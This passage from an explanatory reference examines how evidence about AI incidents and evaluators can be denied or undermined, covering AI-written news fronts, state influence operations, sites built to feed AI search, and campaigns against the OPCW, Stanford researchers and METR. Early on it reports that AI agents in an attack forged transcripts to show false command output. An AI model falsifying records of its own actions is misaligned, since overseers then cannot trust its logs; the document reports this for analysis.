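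Evidence of AI incidents consists mostly of text, such as server logs, transcripts and blog posts. If the results for politicians carry over to companies, real AI incidents would be among the easier things to deny. They may not carry over, because people may give a politician from their own party more benefit of the doubt than they would give a company. Video may also have lost some of its advantage over text since the experiments, which predate the wide availability of convincing AI video. Viewers who have seen several fake videos of robots running from the police may be slower to believe a real one.

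Since the Hugging Face attack, a company confronted with a damaging transcript could also suggest that its own model had forged it. The agents in that attack developed a way to make a transcript show a false result, and METR found transcripts they had spoofed this way. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. Every case METR noticed was a small experiment, but METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones, and a company could cite this in support of its claim. To answer the claim, investigators would need a second record that the model could not alter, such as the logs of the organisation it attacked.

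## Fake news sites, front institutes and sock puppets

People are more likely to believe a forged test result or an invented incident if it comes from a news site or a research institute than from an anonymous account. An influence operation can therefore build a respectable-looking source, publish the claim there and use fake accounts to spread the link. If a newspaper, a politician or an AI assistant then repeats the claim, most people will hear it without learning where it started. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online influence, calls this "narrative laundering" in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

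The operations that investigators exposed in 2026 dealt mostly with AI regulation, data centres and foreign policy. Nobody has shown that any of them attacked an evaluator's finding, but the same methods could be used to spread a false finding.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and asked for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only a written interview, and his email already gave the article's full title. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI, who could find no such reporter.

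Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, describes a site that had published 94 full-length articles since 29 December 2025 without naming an author, editor or owner. The site called its work "independent reporting". Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 69% as fully machine-written and another 28% as partly so, and classified only three articles as human-written.

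Such detectors can be wrong, and in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, Naushad UzZaman of the company Blackbird.AI said that no reliable ones existed. But Pangram flagged 91 of the 94 articles. If people had written all of them, a detector that wrongly flagged one human article in ten would have flagged about nine. Error could explain 91 only if something about the site's style kept misleading Pangram.

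The code that Acutus's site sent to visitors' browsers also suggested that AI was drafting its stories. It included parts of the site's private editing tools. One form had a box for background that "the AI" should use when writing the story, and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. A button was labeled "Generate Story Draft".

A publicly accessible page of data also recorded how Acutus had reviewed each article. An AI reviewer listed possible problems, and someone, presumably a person, marked them as resolved. The median time between the first and last problem being marked as resolved was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed about ten seconds later. The AI reviewer rated 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but Acutus published them anyway. The 44 seconds cover only the time spent marking problems as resolved, so an editor could have read the draft carefully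 beforehand, but the decision to publish those 42 articles makes that less likely.

Some of the people Acutus quoted were real. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. If Johnston is right, Fuller had been answering questions generated by a program. Someone running a fake site to discredit an evaluator could use the same trick to print a respected scientist's honest criticism next to an invented test result.

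Acutus also put pressure on critics of the AI industry. John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus reported that it had asked the clients of his video business, which was unrelated to the podcast, whether they would keep working with him.

### From the site to the super PAC

The evidence about who ran Acutus is weaker than the evidence about how it worked. While the code and the review records were online, anyone could check them. Johnston inferred that "Michael Chen" was a program, and the inference is strong because the code refers to a "reporter agent" that submits interviews.

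Johnston's case that a Republican public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, ran Acutus is circumstantial. He found only four Twitter posts that linked to the site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. The site paid unusual attention to politics in New Hampshire, where Hynes is based. Several articles favoured the causes of Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes. A publicist who had merely found a friendly website might have left some of the same evidence.

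Johnston then linked Novus to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes candidates who want stricter AI laws. Novus lists as a client Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy whose chief executive co-founded the PAC. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes close ties between the consultancy and the PAC, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. About 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI, and they tended to make the same arguments as the PAC. None of this shows that the PAC ordered or paid for an article, and Johnston qualified his conclusion with "if I'm right".

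According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, the PAC Leading the Future replied that it had not known about Acutus and did not use it. It added that a vendor seemed to have used the platform "without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with that vendor. So one of the PAC's contractors probably used Acutus, but in its reply the PAC didn't name the contractor or say what the work was for.

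OpenAI denied any part in it. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or its non-profit arm, Build American AI, and had given them no money. OpenAI later wrote that Brockman and his wife had supported the PAC in a personal capacity. Obsolete finds this unconvincing, because Brockman gave $25 million and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up the PAC. The director of Build American AI also called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI again denied this. These connections justify questioning OpenAI, but they don't show that it knew about Acutus. Johnston's phrase "OpenAI's super PAC" also goes further than his evidence.

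### An invented extremist

In an article that Obsolete quotes in part, Johnston and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers online influencers, later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the ventilation of their data centres.

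A fake opponent can be more useful than a fake supporter, because whoever runs the account can write ugly statements for it and then condemn them. Lorenz and Johnston point out that people associated with the PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman. Someone could do the same to a safety institute by inventing a fanatical admirer who calls for violence against AI companies, and the institute would then have to distance itself from the invented person.

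Others have overstated the link to the PAC. The headline of Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the funding as a fact, but the text refers to accounts "tied to people connected to" the PAC. The newsletter also says that almost everyone who spread the posts was affiliated with the PAC, and it names the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon as one of the people who shared them, but this does not show who wrote the posts.

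Neither newsletter explains how Lorenz and Johnston traced the accounts. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the PAC, Obsolete is hostile to it, and Johnston believes that people around the PAC ran another anonymous account that attacked him personally. The link is a serious allegation and may still be true, but it has not yet been established.

### Paid creators

Build American AI has also paid for posts by real people. In May 2026 Lorenz reported in WIRED that its campaign had approached her and other influencers. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) calls the resulting posts "undisclosed influencer ads".

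A paid creator may sincerely agree with the message. Viewers who see a label such as "sponsored" can tell that the creator was paid, but not necessarily by whom.

Suspicions of payment are also hard to prove. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, noticed that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published similar posts against a bill to keep advanced AI chips from China. He suspected that someone had paid them but did not prove it. Similar wording can come from a paid script, but it can also come from volunteers using wording suggested by a campaign group.

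Groups that want stricter rules fund creators too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a grant programme for online creators called the Digital Media Accelerator. It advertises the programme on its website. Anyone who looks can find out who is paying, which makes this much more open than an unlabelled advertisement. But someone who sees a single video will learn about the grant only if the creator mentions it.

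### The China-linked accounts

Governments and their contractors use many of the same methods. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned.

The first cluster produced comments and images that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The operators posed as ordinary Americans and posted the comments on X next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second cluster attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. One of them described the accounts he ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters.

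From late 2025, a third group of accounts, on X, claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. These claims, which OpenAI calls "entirely false", are the closest thing in the report to a false incident report.

None of the accounts in this group seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not trace them through its own records and relied on their behaviour instead. The accounts repeatedly shared posts from the second cluster, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were new, with few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them without a request from OpenAI. This behaviour is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but weaker evidence of who was in charge.

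OpenAI compares the episode to a 2022 campaign against Lynas Rare Earths, a mining company that planned a processing plant in Texas. A pro-Chinese network used fake accounts to attack the company's reputation. China dominated the rare earths market at the time.

### The International Burke Institute

A much more elaborate operation came to light in August 2026. The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" based in Israel, and its website listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that people in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute.

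OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site had linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name. A Migration Policy Institute study, for example, appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. One of the study's real authors is Kate Hooper, so the operators may have confused the two.

The copied research gave respectability to the institute's own "sovereignty index", which praised Russia and disparaged Western countries. After reading two or three competent articles, a visitor might have assumed that the index was equally sound. A front could similarly place an invented ranking of AI models among genuine safety papers.

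Careless translation in places revealed the site's Russian origin. An article on Germany called the country's three-party government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic light coalition, and "svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light".

People outside OpenAI confirmed much of this. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former experts from her organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, and that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic websites. The institute disputed press coverage in an unsigned statement, which did not address UNICEF's denial.

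A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Honest staff and fake journalists

The people who work for a front may not know that it is one. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators seem to have used an invented person, "Mia Clark", to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees did original research in good faith and apparently had no idea who they were working for.

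This front would have been harder to expose than the Burke Institute. A reader who checked its articles for plagiarism, or phoned one of its researchers, would probably have found nothing wrong. Asking who owned the centre and who paid the salaries would have been more useful.

The same operators made fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which led to official denials. They also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A Polish news site then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

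Some of the other successes the operators claimed may be imaginary. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They were writing reports for their superiors, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

The Iranian operators used existing outlets instead of building their own. They invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US-Iran conflict to small and medium-sized publications. Around a dozen outlets published almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years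 earlier.

### Articles written for AI assistants

Some fronts now write for AI assistants as well as for people. Many assistants search the web before they answer, and "generative engine optimization" means writing pages that they are likely to find and repeat. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that seems to have been designed for this. Piro, an American advertising firm, ran the site, and the Israeli government paid for it.

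The institute published more than 100 unsigned articles in August 2026, mostly defending Israel's position. *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* reports that the institute seems to have no legal existence, address or named staff. An expert quoted by Common Dreams noted that the articles are full of statistics and citations, which language models favour.

Unlike the Burke Institute, Hanover did disclose its sponsor. Piro filed the articles with the US Justice Department, as the law requires of people who work for foreign governments. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* mentions a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page, and Gizmodo quotes the institute's defence that "accountability for the material is not anonymous". But the disclaimer doesn't help someone who asks an AI assistant a question, unless the assistant passes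 it on. The user may see only a claim and the name of a respectable-sounding institute.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy also published tests of AI systems. Its *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) presents evidence that leading chatbots are biased against racial, ethnic and religious groups. For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), the institute put the same 20 questions about an antisemitic conspiracy theory to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. It reported that ChatGPT refuted the theory every time, while Reddit affirmed it about seven times as often as it didn't. These results may be accurate, but the institute named no researchers and apparently published them for AI to read. A front that wanted to contradict a safety institute could publish invented numbers in the same way.

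Evaluators may be easy targets for this method because so few people write about their work. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes how chatbots repeat falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran have planted where reliable information is scarce. An assistant that searches for a new test result might find only two or three pages, and one of them could be wrong, like the blog post that called a genuine AISI report fictional. Acutus seems to have been aimed at AI readers too. Its site gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permissions and included a file for language models that described Acutus as "independent journalism".

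### How far the operations spread

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up as its material spreads beyond its own accounts.

| Category | How far the material has spread | OpenAI's cases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and no further than the operation's own circle | Tariff cartoons and false claims about ChatGPT data |
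| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities, or real communities on one platform | Iranian social media comments |
| 3 | Real communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | News outlets beyond social media | Articles by the invented Iranian journalists |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A change of policy or another concrete response, or a call for violence | None |

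Most of the measured audiences were small. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The Burke Institute's posts got few views, although related Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI did not rate Acutus, but it would rank near the bottom of the scale based on four links on Twitter and a professor's post on LinkedIn.

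The Russian operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI placed in Category 5. In May 2024, none of the five operations it described scored above 2, according to Dark Reading. Operations may be becoming more effective, or OpenAI may just be finding different ones. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, and says the ones that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

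The scale records where a claim has spread, not how many people saw or believed it. A single politician's remark can lift an operation to Category 5 even if few voters hear it, while a video with millions of views might stay in Category 2 because it never left one platform. The scale also tracks only public spread, so it would miss a forged evaluation sent privately to a minister. Answers from AI assistants are similarly hard to track, because each user sees a different one.

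Low reach may also be temporary. OpenAI worried less about the Burke Institute's audience than about what its operators had built, because they could have used it for a bigger campaign later. They might equally have kept spending money on a website that hardly anyone read.

### OpenAI's interest and sincere opposition

OpenAI has a stake in what it reports. It needs data centres, which it calls "a foundation of US technological leadership" in its June report, and it was the target of the false claims about ChatGPT data. Only OpenAI can see the conversations on which it bases much of its attribution. It chooses which cases to publish, and it mainly finds operations that use its own products.

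Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's findings much more easily than others. Anyone can compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals, and the experts listed on its site can say whether they agreed to be listed. Outsiders have much less evidence for checking OpenAI's statement that nobody had compromised ChatGPT users' data. Exposing the fake accounts shows that their stories are worthless as evidence of a breach, but it doesn't prove that no breach occurred.

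Opponents of AI companies have reason to worry about how people will use such reports. Many Americans object to data centres for reasons unrelated to China. According to the Tech Oversight Project, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on them in June 2026. Almost nobody read the operators' posts, so the posts cannot explain a result like that. OpenAI called the debate "legitimate" and wrote that the operators were exploiting existing concerns, but a politician could easily leave that out and accuse the protesters of repeating Chinese propaganda.

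Fortune (2025) reported a similar accusation that involved no foreign government. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. Donors fund AI safety groups, some of them openly, but that doesn't make the public's worries insincere. The questions about falsehood, hidden sources and coordination apply to whoever runs an operation, not to everyone who shares its opinions. If a Chinese network promoted a METR report about an American model, the model's developer might use that as an excuse not to answer the report.

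## Attacks on the evaluating body and its staff

A developer can attack the people who wrote a report instead of answering it. Disputing one finding has a limited effect, because the evaluator will publish another that the developer would have to dispute too, but distrust of the evaluator makes people doubt its later findings as well.

Critics can remove most of the effect of an evaluator's future alarms without disputing any of its tests. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and believes that the evaluator raises the alarm about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. An alarm should then raise the minister's estimate to about 69%. Now suppose critics persuade the minister that there is an even chance the evaluator raises the alarm whatever it finds. The minister should then expect alarms about 95% of dangerous models and 55% of safe ones,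 so an alarm should raise the estimate only to about 30%.

People will ignore an evaluator's warnings if they think it always exaggerates, and its reassurances if they think it works for AI companies. METR's critics made both accusations in autumn 2026. Earlier attacks on an international inspectorate, a US government board and a university research group show what such campaigns can achieve.

### Douma

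On 7 April 2018, during a government assault on the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus, dozens of people died in and around an apartment building. Medics and rescue workers blamed poison gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, sent its fact-finding mission for Syria. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no authority to say who.

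The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April, a week before the inspectors first reached the scene. After that, a finding of no chemical attack would embarrass the three governments, and a finding that there had been one would embarrass Syria and its ally, Russia.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a foreign intelligence service had staged the attack, and the Russian defence ministry named Britain. Later that month Russian diplomats brought 17 Syrians to The Hague, where the OPCW has its headquarters, to say that no chemical attack had happened. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medics who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that officials had coerced them into giving investigators false testimony.

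In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia and Syria then had more reason to attack the OPCW itself, because its next report on Syria could name a culprit.

### The car in The Hague and the Spiez laboratory

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, its Russian counterpart, beside the OPCW's headquarters. Their hire car, parked at the hotel next door, had equipment in the boot for intercepting Wi-Fi logins. The Dutch government expelled them and made the case public in October. Data on one of their laptops linked them to the earlier hacking of anti-doping officials.

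The OPCW was then working on Douma and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. Nobody has shown which files the four men wanted. They also had train tickets to Switzerland, and the Dutch said they planned to target the Spiez laboratory there, which analyses samples for the OPCW.

The day after the Dutch stopped them, Lavrov announced that he had confidential results from the Spiez laboratory. He said it had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, in the Salisbury samples, and that Britain and the United States had used BZ but Russia had not. He asked why the OPCW's report had left this out.

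The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ finding came from a control sample. It includes samples it has prepared itself among those it sends to a laboratory, to check that the laboratory detects what is in them. One of these contained a chemical used to make BZ and had nothing to do with Salisbury. Lavrov had presented a successful quality check as evidence of a cover-up. He did not say how he obtained the results, and nobody has shown that they came from hacking.

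AI evaluators plant material to test their own methods. For example, an evaluator might add invented transcripts of a model cheating to a set of real ones, to see whether its screening program catches them. Someone who leaked only the planted transcripts could make it look as if the evaluator had found cheating and kept quiet.

### The dissenting inspectors

The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in Douma. Two of the OPCW's own inspectors disagreed with parts of the case and had started objecting before the dispute became public.

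A chemist whom the OPCW calls Inspector B emailed his managers in June 2018 about an edited draft of the mission's interim report. The draft said there was enough evidence to conclude that chlorine, or a similar chemical, had probably come from two gas cylinders at the scene. He wrote that the samples contained only traces of chlorinated compounds, which ordinary products such as household bleach could also produce. The traces were measured in parts per billion, and he objected that the draft omitted these concentrations. The symptoms also bothered him, because chlorine has a strong smell and usually gives people time to flee, but many of the dead seemed to have collapsed close together, with foam at their mouths.

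Ian Henderson, an engineer, studied the two cylinders, one of which lay on a roof terrace above a hole in the concrete and the other on a bed under a hole in the ceiling. He argued that a fall from an aircraft should have damaged the cylinders more, given the damage to the concrete, and that the hole in the terrace looked more like the work of an explosive shell. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. That would mean the scene was staged, whereas cylinders dropped from the air must have come from the government, because the rebels had no aircraft.

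These were reasonable arguments. The inspectors had collected their samples two weeks or more after the attack, and chlorine disperses quickly, so low readings could not settle the question. The OPCW also seems to have accepted part of the chemist's objection, because the interim report it published in July 2018 left out the disputed conclusion and said work on the results was continuing.

The mission then commissioned separate analyses of the cylinders from experts in three countries, who found the damage consistent with a fall from the air. The mission thought an explosion was unlikely to have made the hole in the terrace, because the usual fragment marks were missing. But its final report did not mention Henderson's analysis. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, later said that Henderson's paper dealt with who was responsible, which was outside the mission's remit. This explanation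 is not very convincing, since the mission's own experts had considered the same physical question.

### How Russia used the dispute

In May 2019 a group of British academics sceptical of Western accounts of the Syrian war published Henderson's paper. WikiLeaks released the chemist's email in November. In January 2020 Russia organised an informal meeting of UN Security Council members, at which Henderson spoke by video. That October it invited José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, to address the Council in support of the dissenters. Other members voted to block Bustani, so Russia's ambassador read his speech.

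The inspectors had argued that the evidence did not support the official conclusion, and Henderson also judged it more likely that the cylinders had been placed by hand. Russian officials treated this as confirmation that rescue workers had staged the attack with Western help and that Western governments controlled the OPCW. Neither inspector had produced evidence for either claim. Their dissent was honest, and Henderson defended his openly. Russia used it in a campaign that also included an attempted break-in and a misrepresented control sample.

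In February 2020, the OPCW reported on its inquiry into the leaks. The investigators concluded that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. They said Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had played a minor supporting role, which his supporters dispute. The chemist had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias said the two were not whistleblowers, but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

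The inquiry was about confidentiality, so it could not show which side was right about the cylinders. The OPCW also answered a technical argument partly by stressing the junior roles of the men who had made it.

On 27 January 2023, the team the OPCW had set up to identify culprits gave a fuller answer. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The team used 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, simulations of the cylinders' fall and models of how the gas would have spread. It concluded that very high concentrations of chlorine could explain the symptoms. It also investigated the claims of staging and found no concrete information to support them. The dissenters' supporters still reject the report, but the evidence for an air attack is now much stronger than when the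 two men objected.

The OPCW continued to function despite the campaign. In April 2021, its members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights over other chemical attacks. But nearly four years passed between the mission's final report and the report that dealt with staging in detail, and during that time anyone who wanted to dismiss the OPCW could quote its former staff.

### The Disinformation Governance Board

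The US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board on 27 April 2022. It said the board would coordinate the department's existing work on false information, such as rumours that smugglers spread among migrants, and would have no power over what Americans wrote. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth". The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August. The board had not yet published anything, so its opponents had no findings to dispute.

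Much of the opposition was legitimate. A security department had created a body with an alarming name and could not clearly explain what the body would do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, was among those that asked the department to reconsider.

Other attacks targeted the board's director, Nina Jankowicz, and some were misleading. A widely shared clip seemed to show her proposing that approved people edit other users' tweets. She was describing a feature Twitter was already testing, which let users add notes to posts. She received threats and resigned when the department suspended the board. She later sued Fox News for defamation, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024.

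### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group founded in 2019, studied how people misuse the internet. During the 2020 US election, it worked with three other organisations to track false claims about voting, and the partners reported some posts, covering 4,832 web addresses, to social media companies. The companies acted on about 35% of the addresses, mostly by adding a warning label, and removed about 13%.

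After the election, the researchers counted about 22 million tweets connected with the false stories they had tracked. The count measured how far the stories had spread, and most of the tweets were never reported to anyone. Critics nevertheless used the figure to claim that the researchers had got 22 million tweets censored.

In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford for the researchers' correspondence. Conservative activists sued the university and individual researchers, and the legal costs reached millions of dollars. Blogs and podcasts portrayed Renée DiResta, research manager of the Stanford Internet Observatory, as a villain. Her *In an alternate universe* describes articles that cast her as the head of a secret cabal. The stories built on the fact that she had once been a student intern at the CIA. One post on X accused her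 of "brainwashing all of the local elections officials" to help steal the 2020 election from Donald Trump.

The free-speech concerns had a factual basis. Students who helped to start the election project had been interns at the federal agency responsible for election security, and both officials and researchers reported posts to social media companies, which the government could regulate. A related Stanford project on vaccines warned the companies that even true stories about side effects could discourage vaccination. People can reasonably object to that without believing in a conspiracy. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over the government's contacts with the companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that those contacts caused their injuries. It did not decide whether officials had broken the law, and three justices dissented.

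The newsletter Platformer reported the same month that Stanford was winding the observatory down. DiResta and the observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had both left. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the group and said the group's founding grants were running out, so the attacks were probably not the only cause. The university ended the election research but said other projects would continue. The attacks on the election project had put this unrelated work at risk too. DiResta lists several examples, including work on child safety and an investigation of a covert Pentagon influence operation.

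### METR in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and named METR as an example. Critics responded within days. In a post on X, Bass (2026) announced the results of an "audit" of Anthropic's finances and wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Barrabi (2026), in the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, traced METR's roots to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members worry about AI, and its wealthiest supporters fund much of the research on AI safety.

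Gyges (2026) made a more careful case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointing out that METR had about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and depended on Anthropic's permission for access. METR also accepted free use of the companies' models, which has a cash value. Gyges quoted METR's own statement that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that hosted some of those employees.

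The Foundation for Freedom Online, an American campaign group, then linked METR to the earlier fight over social media. Its director, Mike Benz, had helped popularise the accusations against the Stanford researchers. The foundation's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety groups to the early "censorship industry", which it describes as supposedly neutral experts who used government ties and media pressure to gain power over technology.

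### Checking the claims

The most serious accusation, that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, is false as stated. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free model credits, which are worth a lot of money. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of credits.

Bass's wider argument is about indirect money. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a main source of money for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds many AI safety groups. Bass says Good Ventures held Anthropic shares worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Fortune (2025) put Anthropic's value at $60 billion in February 2025, and the same 15-fold rise would bring it to $900 billion, so the figures are at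 least plausible.

The link from there to METR is weaker. Gyges found that METR had mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but had received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspected that everyone involved had expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof. METR's website lists many other donors, so this connection doesn't show that METR depends on Anthropic's share price.

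Bass can also explain almost any evidence in a way that fits the theory, so no report from METR could count against it. On this theory, METR is protecting its funders' investment when it reassures people about Anthropic, and when it warns about Anthropic's models, the warning makes them sound powerful and brings in more money.

The claims about personal ties are mostly accurate. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. The dates are consistent with this, but they do not show when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the appointment. Fortune confirms that in January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky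 had led Open Philanthropy, which funded the organisation METR grew out of, but he did not lead METR. Gyges therefore overstates the tie when he compares METR to an auditor one of whose executives had married the client's sister.

Gyges also accused METR of failing to correct the idea that it resembled a banking regulator. But METR had already warned, in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, that the public should not treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

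In its article, the Foundation for Freedom Online makes few checkable claims about METR. It says that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the US government. Even if both are true, neither suggests that METR's tests are wrong. The article's main example of someone moving from social media policy to AI is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation, which is different work from testing models for dangerous abilities.

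The censorship comparison is weak for METR, which mostly tests what models can do on a computer. It is stronger for CAISI, which in 2025 counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. A government body that scores political statements is judging speech, and people can fairly ask who chose the questions. But the foundation accuses the whole field without distinguishing that kind of test from tests of hacking ability.

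### Open criticism or disinformation?

Joe Bak-Coleman made the most detailed criticism later in the autumn. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) mapped the connections between billionaires, AI companies, charities and the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. He asked how people would react if oil companies' investors funded charities that set up the oil industry's inspectors. The map is openly available, and he asked readers to report mistakes.

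The table applies the three questions from the start of this reference to each critic.

| Critic | Is a central claim false? | Is the source hidden? | Is the spread secretly coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass | Yes, the "payroll" claim | No, he posted under his own name | No evidence |
| Gyges | No, though one comparison is exaggerated | Possibly a pen name, but no invented identity | No evidence |
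| Foundation for Freedom Online | Mostly opinion | The group is named, the individual writers are not | No evidence |
| Bak-Coleman | None found | No | No evidence |

On the available evidence, none of this meets the definition of disinformation. Bass, Barrabi, Gyges and the foundation were all reacting to the same proposal from Amodei, so the publication of their articles within about a week doesn't imply that they coordinated. Bass's false claim is misinformation if he believes it, and nothing suggests that he doesn't.

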